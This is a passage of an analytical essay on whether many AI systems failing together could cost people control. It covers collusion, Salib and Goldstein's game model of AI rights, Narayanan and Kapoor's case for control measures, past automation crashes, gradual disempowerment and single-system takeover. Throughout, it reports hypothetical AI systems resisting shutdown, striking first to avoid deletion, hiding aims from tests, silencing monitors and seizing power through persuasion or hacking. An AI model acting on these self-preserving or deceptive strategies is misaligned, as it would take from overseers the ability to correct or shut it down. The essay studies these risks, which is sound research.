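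Whether involving more participants makes a conspiracy harder depends on how many of them it needs. Drexler expects larger conspiracies to be more fragile. A commenter objected that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler's claim fits a plot to pass off a deceptive answer, which fails if one critic in twenty speaks up, so more critics make it harder. The commenter's claim fits a coup, which can succeed with only some of the members, so a bigger circle may make it easier to find them.

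Christiano's scenario is closer to the coup. Its AI systems also interact every day, exchanging messages and seeing the results, which puts them mostly on the left side of Drexler's table. Drexler gives good reasons to think that people could build groups of AI systems in which collusion would be hard. It is much less clear that companies would run the whole economy this way, because limits on memory and communication would also hinder useful work.

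### Why AI systems might prefer trade to an alliance

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, and others think that AI systems would stay divided even without such limits. On this view, AI systems with differing aims have no particular reason to side with each other against people, and they would gain more from trade and law than from war. Two systems don't share an interest just because both are software. One might aim to prove theorems and another to expand a shipping company. Both need computers and electricity, and either might lose less by trading with people for them than by fighting.

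A commenter on Drexler's argument pointed out that people and two AI systems could form three alliances of two against one, only one of which would unite the AI systems against people. The commenter expected the AI systems whose aims were closest to people's to side with people, as democracies with similar values sided with each other in the Second World War.

Hanson had earlier given a legal version of the argument. He suggested that people living alongside much more capable robots would be like retirees choosing a country to live in. They would have few skills to offer and would mostly need the inhabitants to respect property. The robots would also need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law protected people's savings, robots that robbed people would weaken their own protection from one another.

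Some arithmetic shows when this might work. Suppose that people own a share s of the world's wealth and that many AI systems divide the remainder equally. The AI systems could all join an attack that succeeds with probability p. It would destroy a fraction c of all wealth, and the AI systems would share what was left, or end up with nothing if they lost. An attack pays on average only if

p(1 − c) > 1 − s.

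If people own 10% and the war would destroy 20%, even certain victory would leave the AI systems worse off. If people own everything, the right-hand side is zero and any chance of victory makes war worthwhile for the AI systems. The number of AI systems cancels out of the formula because it divides the gains from both peace and war. Having many AI systems therefore helps only if their aims differ enough to stop them agreeing on an attack or on how to share the proceeds.

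Different aims might not stop AI systems from acting together against people. Another commenter pointed out that two systems could want entirely different futures and still both prefer to kill everyone and flip a coin for the universe, rather than give people time to switch them both off. Each would have a half chance of getting the future it wants instead of no chance. Barnett's argument therefore requires each system to have something to lose if the existing order ends, as well as different aims.

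AI systems could also keep laws that protect them from one another but don't protect people. European settlers in many colonies enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. The legal argument is strongest if people and AI systems depend on the same courts in ways that are hard to separate. Even then, Hanson's retirees would keep their savings and be rich, but they might have little influence over the future even if no AI system broke the law.

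### A proposal to give AI systems legal rights

Under today's law, AI systems own nothing, so a system with its own aims would have little to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing this. They consider AI systems of very roughly human ability that reason strategically and are at least partly misaligned. A company that owns such a system will want to replace it with a better-aligned one, and the state will support the company. Because the system can foresee this, each side has a reason to disable the other first. Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with the following payoffs, listing the AI systems' payoff first in each pair.

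| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI systems hold back** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other. People attack by shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AI systems attack by permanently stopping people from pursuing their goals. If people attack, the AI systems get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI systems in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, and Salib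 and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation too.

Threats of punishment would not help, since the AI systems already expect people to delete them. A right not to be deleted would help only in some versions of the game. Because that right benefits AI systems but leaves people worse off, the systems would also have reason to doubt that people would keep honouring it. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm, which companies already have.

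A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Smaller contracts are more credible because a court could enforce them against either side. For example, an AI system could invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each trade leaves both sides better off, and an attack would end all later trades. In one worked example, a surprise attack earns the attacker 10 and its victim nothing, a mutual attack earns each side 2, and a round of honest trade earns each side 4. Three rounds of trade therefore earn each side 12, more than the 10 from a surprise attack.

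Peace is not guaranteed even then, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. But the prospect of more rounds of trade can justify accepting a higher risk of attack. On these figures, a side that could trade for three rounds should do so only if it thinks the chance of an immediate attack is below 50%. With ten rounds ahead, that threshold rises to about 94%.

The three-round example works only if a side that attacks in the last round ends up with 10 in total. If the attacker kept the 8 it had already earned from trade and gained 10 more, it would do best to attack at the end. The other side would foresee this and attack sooner. The proposal is more convincing if neither side knows when the trading will stop.

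Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to last a long time. Even an AI system that was better than people at every task might pay them to maintain its servers, so that it could spend its limited computing time on something more valuable. Trade could break down if AI systems were short of something that people need to live, such as energy. Rights would also make no difference to a system that could win a war with almost no losses and had no use for human labour. They admit that a weaker system might use its new wealth to reach that position. They therefore suggest that the law forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight.

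Of all these arguments, theirs needs the least variety among AI systems. Their game has only two players, "humans" and "AIs", and they suggest that this may not be a simplification, because copies that have identical goals and can coordinate amount to a single decision-maker. Their proposal would give even a united group of AI systems less reason to attack, but it would not keep failures apart. It does require AI systems and people to want different enough things that each has something to sell the other. They would still deny AI systems a right to copy themselves, because a system that could easily coordinate with many copies might no longer gain from keeping the peace.

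A shared fault could still be dangerous under this arrangement. Suppose people shut down some servers for repairs and every copy of one model mistakes this for the start of an attack. All the copies would then have the same reason to strike at the same moment, although continued trade would have been better for them. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak, partly because this would give them more reason to believe that people intend to cooperate.

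Enforcement is a harder problem. Salib and Goldstein assume that judges, police and soldiers will apply the law by default, but in Christiano's scenario AI systems do much of this work. A court could then protect people's property only if those systems carried out its orders. Besides courts, Salib and Goldstein want people to keep some means of inflicting losses on AI systems in a war. They argue that an off switch would be useful even if it worked only some of the time, and that a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency would also be useful.

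## The case that people keep the decisive controls and recover from shared failures

Some researchers accept that many AI systems may fail together but doubt that people would lose control as a result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the most detailed version of this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect it to transform the economy over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without any technical breakthrough. If they are right, a shared fault could cause a serious accident, but people could repair the damage.

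### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. A breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines.

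They expect the slowest change where errors are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models fail in ways that testers miss. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

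Other evidence suggests fast adoption. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and say AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such counts measure access. They note in a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Neither figure measures how many critical decisions AI makes, which matters more for shared failures.

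Slow adoption would help because a system has to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones. A robot that stole paper clips because its owner had asked for them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. This is a good reason to expect companies to weed out clumsy systems, but a deceptively aligned system, which hides its aims, would do well in the minor jobs too. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to catch it. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good test results less informative.

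### Control without good aims

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, whatever their aims, than try to give powerful systems the right aims, as much AI safety research does. They also doubt that having a person approve every action would work, because the person would end up approving everything without real review, or the company would lose business to a competitor with fewer checks.

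They recommend methods between these two extremes that engineers already use elsewhere. Suppose a water company lets an AI system adjust its pumps. The company can give the system access only to the pumps, which security engineers call least privilege. It can also fit a simple device that shuts the pumps down when the pressure gets too high, make sure staff can undo any change, and audit the system's decisions every month. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic equipment already handles whatever happens too fast for people, while people control the plant as a whole. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

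Simple protections have an advantage against correlated failure. A pressure switch shares no weights or training data with the AI system that runs the pumps, so whatever misleads the AI system is unlikely to disable the switch. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest using language models to judge whether proposed actions are safe, and having simpler AI systems oversee more capable ones. These controls lack that advantage, because a judge built from the same base model as the system it judges could share its faults. Their case is stronger for switches, access limits and backups than for AI monitors.

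They also expect companies to want control, because unreliable AI is bad for business. They note that among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety caused much of the difference, though a handful of companies is a small sample. They acknowledge that social media companies have faced much weaker pressure, because it is hard to prove which harms their products caused. Correlated failure may weaken incentives in a similar way, because a bank that picks the same AI model as its rivals makes a joint failure worse for everyone but bears only part of the loss.

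Since some failures will get through, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience. Following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, they define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They recommend early warning systems, requirements to report failures, and better defences for whatever an AI system or attacker might target. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one widely used model would expose every product built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour more competition and more openly available models, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever existed.

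### What AI systems decide in 2026

Most official accounts of AI in power grids describe systems that advise people, who can ignore the advice if they distrust it. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, uses machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes real-time tools that give operators insights and recommendations but leave the decisions to them. A US national laboratory is developing a tool to help control-room staff interpret alarms. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi describes the role of such AI as assisting operators, but also automating repetitive tasks.

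There is pressure to delegate more to AI. The American Public Power Association, summarising a paper by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), reports that control room operators need ever more attention and knowledge to do their work, which leads many to consider AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA and other countries' cybersecurity agencies, is written for companies that connect AI to physical equipment. The risks it lists include models that gradually stop matching the process they describe and AI that bypasses safety procedures.

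AI has controlled some industrial equipment directly for years. In 2018 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its software was adjusting the cooling in several Google data centres by itself. A local control system checked each instruction against limits engineers had set, and staff could return to the ordinary control rules at any time. These safeguards are very close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Telephone and internet companies are trying to go further. They grade their networks on an industry scale from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), and China Mobile aimed to reach level 4 by 2025.

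In policing, AI mostly identifies people for officers to investigate. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, but an officer decides whether to stop anyone. The officer's judgement is a safeguard only if it is independent of the match. After a false match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, Robert Williams, the city agreed in 2024 that its officers would no longer arrest people based solely on facial recognition.

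Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, which is a large gap because Christiano's scenario depends partly on who controls the armed forces. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) that their account of slow adoption fails for military AI because armies fear falling behind an enemy, taxpayers and civilians bear many of the consequences of military mistakes, and secrecy hides failures. The Pentagon's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the start of operations in Iran in 2026, less than a day after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a national security risk.

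Sullivan also reports that AI tools helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, or about one every 14 minutes. Officers can still refuse a strike, but checking every target properly takes more staff as targets arrive faster. Nobody outside the military knows how accurate the tools are. The public evidence supports the claim that AI influences whom armies attack, but not that AI commands them.

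AI has taken over routine decisions most fully in monitoring other AI, because no company could hire enough people to read everything its models write. Since 2025 Anthropic has run separate AI classifiers alongside its most capable models to block dangerous answers about biological weapons while the model is still writing them. People set the rules and can withdraw a model, but they don't see most individual decisions. Withdrawing a model would also disable every product that depends on it.

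The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report warns about that dependence. It says that a few companies dominate the market for general-purpose AI, and that if hospitals, banks and other critical organisations all relied on a few systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once. The 2026 edition covers a narrower range of risks, and its chapter on systemic risks deals with jobs and human autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern raised in the 2025 edition. They say that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and that this much concentration would be a bigger problem than the accident itself.

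### August 2007: funds that sold the same shares

People have already recovered from several shared failures of automated systems. In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer model suffered huge losses, although the wider stock market showed little sign of a crisis at first. The funds kept their trades secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated the losses in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) by simulating a simple strategy of the same general type, which buys shares that have recently done badly and bets against those that have done well.

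Their simulated strategy lost 1.16% on the Tuesday, 2.83% on the Wednesday and 2.86% on the Thursday, then gained 5.92% on the Friday. Real funds magnified such returns by borrowing. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, a fund would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days and then earned about 24% on what was left.

Khandani and Lo suspected that one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then sold too, either to limit their risk or because lenders demanded money, and this pushed prices further. Each fund's model could have been working as designed. The funds lost money together because they had made similar bets with borrowed money.

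Prices recovered once the forced selling stopped, but some funds did not. A fund that sold everything on Thursday night kept its full loss and missed Friday's gain. Goldman Sachs and other investors put $3 billion into one of the bank's funds, which had lost about 30% in a week. The forced-selling explanation is inferred from simulated trades, though it fits the sudden reversal well.

### May 2010: a crash and a five-second pause

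On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Staff of the two federal market regulators published a reconstruction of the crash that September.

Regulators traced the crash to a single large sale in an already nervous market. At 2:32 pm, a trading firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged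 more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

An automatic rule at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise. Many shares were still trading at absurd prices, some for a cent and some for $100,000, because firms had withdrawn their normal offers. Most returned to reasonable prices by 3 pm. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

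No person could have decided on a five-second pause in time. People had written the rule beforehand, and it was simple enough not to share the trading programs' fault. Regulators extended the idea by requiring pauses in individual shares, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a good example of learning from a failure. The recovery didn't require anyone to understand the crash, either. In 2015, nearly five years later, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with having contributed to it through fake orders, and researchers still disagree about how much he mattered. (Trading agents built on the same language model could fail together for another reason, by making correlated errors.)

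### July 2024: a faulty update to security software

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small update about what to look for. The software tried to read a 21st item of data when it had received only 20, and because it ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mistake. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

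CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but most of those that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians often had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If all 8.5 million crashed machines had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 working years. Thousands of organisations made the repairs in parallel, and CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again by 29 July.

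Meanwhile, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand and British doctors used paper records. But Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the backlog. The airline put the cost at $500 million. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in total.

Of the three cases, this one most resembles a failure of AI monitors, because the common cause was a protective program. Every affected customer had trusted the same company's update, and a second copy of the same software would have crashed too. Macs and Linux computers were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were switched off at the time.

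### What people could do because the faults had no purpose

In all three cases, people could act from outside the system that had failed. Investors with cash could buy shares, exchanges could cancel trades, and technicians could delete the faulty CrowdStrike file. The failed software did not block these actions. The deleted file did not restore itself, and no trading program acted to keep the exchange open.

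Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that technicians repair 20% of the failing machines every day. After ten days, about 11% of the original number are still failing. Now suppose that each machine still failing at the end of a day disables, on average, a quarter of a repaired machine overnight. The total never falls, because 80% of the machines remain each evening and

0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

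Ordinary computer worms spread this way without a purpose, and people have stopped them by closing the security holes they used. A capable AI system with the goal of surviving might look for another hole or persuade someone to leave the first one open.

Christiano replies to the comparison with past accidents that the catastrophe he describes might begin like one of them, but the capable systems left afterwards would resist removal. In *What failure looks like*, he also finds it hard to see how people without AI's help could withstand such a cascade of failures unless they had already made a large and expensive effort to depend less on machines.

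Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that an AI system would need the means to resist a shutdown as well as the goal of resisting. A system that can only operate the pumps at a water plant cannot rewrite its own permissions or disable a switch it has no connection to. Christiano assumes that people will already have given AI systems the means to resist, because he expects competition to make people hand over that much power, including control of the police and armies that would enforce a shutdown. So they disagree mainly about how much power people will delegate, although Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment speculative.

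The three recoveries show that people can repair widespread failures quickly when the fault is passive and the fallbacks work. They don't show how well people would do against AI systems that resist. History is also a biased sample, because nobody could be around to study a joint failure that had permanently ended human control. We would therefore see three recoveries whether the chance of a permanent loss was zero or small.

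### Trends that would make recovery harder

Manual fallbacks disappear if nobody practises them. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions loses concentration and eventually the skill to judge them. He cited the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine. It stopped so often with meaningless error messages that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case the operator restarted the machine repeatedly, unaware that each restart delivered another dose. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject this kind of oversight, so the example counts against one popular safeguard, not their whole argument.

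Some failures already happen too fast for people to intervene. In May 2026, NERC issued its most serious level of alert about data centres and other large computing sites. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in some events more than 1,000 megawatts of computing demand dropped off the grid within seconds. This disturbs the balance of supply and demand much as the sudden loss of a large power station does. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) warns that such events leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

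A shared rule can make many facilities disconnect from the grid at once, as happened in northern Virginia in July 2024. A power line fault caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 60 data centres, which had together been using about 1,500 megawatts, switched to their own backup power at nearly the same time. The protective equipment at many of them disconnected after a set number of dips and had to be reconnected by hand. No AI made these decisions. Operators kept the grid running, but automatic equipment has to handle the first seconds of such an event, so recovery will depend more on rules that people have chosen and tested in advance.

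Repair also becomes harder when the repair tools depend on what has failed. In October 2021, a maintenance command accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other and from the internet. A bug in the software that should have blocked the command let it through. The outage disabled many of the tools that engineers normally used for repairs, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook was offline for about six hours. If engineers come to rely on AI to diagnose faults and write repairs, a fault in a widely used model could disable both the services that depend on it and the tools for repairing them. A company can reduce this risk by keeping some tools and staff that work without the model, but they will seem wasteful in years without a failure.

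Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about the weak points in their case. In a May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that organisations' slow adoption of AI doesn't hold attackers back. They say power grids, hospitals, schools and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk, and they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They still prefer resilience to tight restrictions on AI, because they doubt such restrictions could keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for more than a few months. But if resilience depends on investment that governments haven't made, their argument describes what people could do more than what they are likely to do.

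Their 2025 guide also says in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a more capable successor. Narayanan repeated the qualification in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the framework "unless and until" some such break occurs. They maintain that self-improvement would not remove limits that lie outside an AI system, such as the need for permission to operate a power plant. This holds as long as the limits are enforced by people or by equipment that AI cannot alter.

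## The case that control can be lost without a simultaneous failure

Many researchers take the loss of control seriously but doubt that it would come from many AI systems failing at once. Some expect people to hand over control in small steps, each of which makes sense at the time, until they can't take it back. Others expect one system to become so much more capable than the rest that it could take control on its own. If either group is right, people could lose control even if they prevented every simultaneous failure.

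### Getting what is easy to measure

Christiano described a gradual loss of this kind in the first half of *What failure looks like*. He notes that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't show whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because there is no quick test for that. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps far more with persuading Bob than with advising him.

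Suppose a city judges its police by the number of crimes people report, and an AI system looks for ways to reduce that number. Some of its changes prevent burglaries, while others make burglaries tedious to report. Officials notice this and start asking residents how safe they feel. The system then finds ways to make residents feel safe. Christiano thinks people could stay ahead for a while by improving the measures like this, but that the work would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning. People would then give it to other AI systems, which they would again have to judge by measurable results.

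People can lose control of AI systems even if no system defects. Each system does what its training rewarded and may obey every order it receives. Christiano expects that people really would get richer for a while, that educated people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and that a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that people have lost control.

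In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Shulman doubted that such a halfway state could last. He argued that if AI systems were mostly on people's side, people would immediately use them to build better ones and undo the damage, and that if people had already lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose nearly everything else. Christiano had already conceded that the first half of his post was misleading about timing. He expected the gradual phase to be brief, with an open takeover perhaps about a year later, and had emphasised it because he thought it was the last chance to act. In a later discussion he said that if a catastrophe did happen, people would fairly likely never organise well enough to put up a fight. In that case there might be no sudden break.

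### Competition that continues whoever takes part

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks that looking for the AI system at fault can miss the real cause. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that continue no matter which people or machines carry them out. For example, if one of a group of friends walking to a restaurant gets distracted, the others keep going and she soon catches up. Different friends may lead at different times, but they all still arrive. Critch worries that economic competition could push people out of control of the economy in the same way.

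His main example is a set of companies he calls the production web. Software firms sell a program that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it grow faster, so their competitors have to use it too, and later programs replace the engineers. Automated companies close deals so quickly that they prefer to trade with one another. Eventually automated builders, power companies and robot factories supply everything the other automated companies need. The companies sell people cheap goods for years, but they no longer depend on human workers or customers. They then have no business reason to leave people enough farmland and drinking water.

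Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, programs replace engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, so stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends with human extinction. Shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would change little, because a competitor would take over its role. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, said that market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, explains more in such cases than the choices of particular firms.

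Critch also describes how a single fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Two hostile countries each build a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything the country has. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone, although the other system may have worked as its builders intended. Having officials approve the launch doesn't help if the faulty system misinforms them. More accurate detectors would make the war less likely, but the danger would remain as long as the countries deterred each other in this way.

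A reader of Critch's post asked where an aligned company would fit into the production web. Such a company could be just as automated and trade just as fast, so the reader wanted to know at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Critch doesn't really answer this in his story, because the companies' true aims are opaque from the start and turn out to conflict with human survival. The story is still about misaligned systems, even though none of them has to betray anyone.

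But a version with faithful AI systems is possible. Suppose that 100 people each own an AI system that can build a factory. Each factory earns its owner 10 but costs each of the 100 people 1 through pollution, so the owner gains 9 by building it. If all 100 systems serve their owners faithfully, they build all 100 factories, and each person earns 10 and loses 100. People normally use laws to prevent this, so governments would have to fail as well. One reason to expect that, according to Critch, is that countries compete for companies. But faithful AI systems might also help governments negotiate and enforce a common rule.

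### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments might have less reason to protect people. They say economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to function. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A government that depends on workers' taxes has reason not to neglect them completely.

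If AI could do nearly all the work, institutions would no longer need people and would be harder for people to steer. A strike has no effect on a company without human staff, and consumers without wages have little to spend. A state that got most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, because the instructions would increasingly come from institutions that could manage without people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

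Competition drives the change here too, partly because copying an AI system is much quicker than training a human expert. Even the expectation of automation can bring it forward. If students think AI will soon do accounting, fewer of them learn it, so companies have fewer accountants to hire and need AI more.

People might not feel poor while this happened. Suppose that people direct 99% of all spending at first and AI systems direct 1%. If human-directed spending grows by 3% a year and AI-directed spending by 20%, AI systems direct half of all spending after about 30 years. After 50 years, people are more than four times as rich as they were but direct less than 5% of all spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford basic necessities. The figures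 in the example amount to a loss of control only if people can't redirect what the AI systems spend, because otherwise the systems are just managing money for them.

Kulveit and colleagues add that disempowerment is especially likely if several institutions drift away from serving people "in a correlated way". Normally one institution can restrain another, as when voters get a government to regulate companies. Cheap AI labour could make companies and governments less dependent on people at about the same time, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The institutions would then have a common cause of failure even if the AI systems shared no fault.

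### Whether people would let it happen

Critics complain that the gradual accounts leave out too many steps. One online commenter found both Christiano's and Kulveit's versions highly speculative and saw no clear model of which factors were critical. The commenter argued that AI systems might be better than people at managing complexity and coordinating, so a world full of them could be much better run. They could also forecast the results of a foolish instruction before anyone carried it out. The commenter thought inequality might grow but did not expect humanity as a whole to lose control.

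Others replied that a few people who ignored the forecasts, or liked what they predicted, might be enough. The commenter answered that reasonable people would notice if the world became that fragile and would act, as they do about cyberattacks. When the commenter asked for a measure of human agency that had been falling, a defender of the gradual view admitted having looked for decades without finding a satisfactory one. This is a serious weakness, because without such a measure it is hard to tell a gradual loss of control from ordinary economic change, or to say what evidence would count against the gradual view.

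Christiano has tried to fill one gap in the argument by explaining why people couldn't just replace bad AI systems with better ones. He thinks they might run out of time. He found it plausible that massive investment in alignment would start only 5 to 10 years before AI began to transform the world very quickly, and that people might still not have solved the problem by then.

Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that gradual accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI, and thinks this could reverse the trend or send it in a new direction. People also react to what they expect. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, and the belief that AI will soon take over could disrupt society long before AI is capable of taking over.

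Jedlička is right that resistance could change the outcome, but the gradual accounts do consider it. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks they would be poorly directed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their wealth to weaken political resistance. Neither side has much evidence about how strong the resistance would be. Resistance might not make people safer, since a violent conflict over AI could be the kind of shock that Christiano expects to set off a joint failure.

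### One system far ahead of the rest

In the older argument about AI takeover, one system is enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI system that gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. Until it has that lead, it has good reason to behave well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the related argument that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding what they produce, so a superintelligent system would have aims that nobody chose and would take the resources people need to live. On this view, it would hardly matter whether all the weaker AI systems worked perfectly.

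How far ahead one system gets depends largely on the speed of progress. Suppose that two laboratories follow the same path, one of them six months behind, and that the capability of their systems doubles every T months. The leader's advantage is then a factor of

2^(6/T).

If capability doubles once a year, the factor is only about 1.4, and the rival's systems might be able to keep the leader's in check. The factor is 64 if capability doubles every month and about 67 million if it doubles every week. The formula leaves out theft and imitation, which help rivals catch up, and nobody knows how large a factor would be decisive.

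O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues argue in *Paths to failure* that a world with many powerful AI systems might not stay that way. If each system can improve itself, they say, the one that improves fastest will pull ahead, and it would have nothing to gain from cooperating with the others because it could learn any skill they had. That reason is not enough, because even a system that is better at everything can gain from trade, as Salib and Goldstein pointed out. *Paths to failure* also describes a takeover from within, in which a company or state uses AI to dominate the world but relies on it for so many decisions that its leaders become figureheads.

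Christiano's scenario also becomes more like a single-system takeover when AI improves quickly. Wide deployment takes time, and *What failure looks like* says it becomes less likely the faster AI improves. The same basic problems would then occur inside one laboratory. Like Magma in Cotra's story, the laboratory might run thousands of instances of its newest model, some checking the others' work, while everyone outside still used much weaker systems.

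It is hard to say whether this would be a failure of one system or of many. O'Connell and colleagues count any number of AI systems as one if they pursue the same goal. By that definition, thousands of instances that share the goal of keeping their model running are a single system, while thousands in which each aims for a high score on its own work are many systems, even if their weights are identical. The laboratory's staff might see the same thing in both cases, because the monitors would have stopped reporting problems.

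The speed of progress therefore changes which protections could work. If the danger arises inside one laboratory, competition between companies offers little help, because no rival has a system strong enough to intervene. Slow adoption by hospitals and power companies can't prevent the danger either. But the laboratory's systems would not yet run power stations or police forces, so they would have to use persuasion, hacking or invention to gain the power that companies and governments have already handed to AI systems in Christiano's main scenario.

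### What people would notice first

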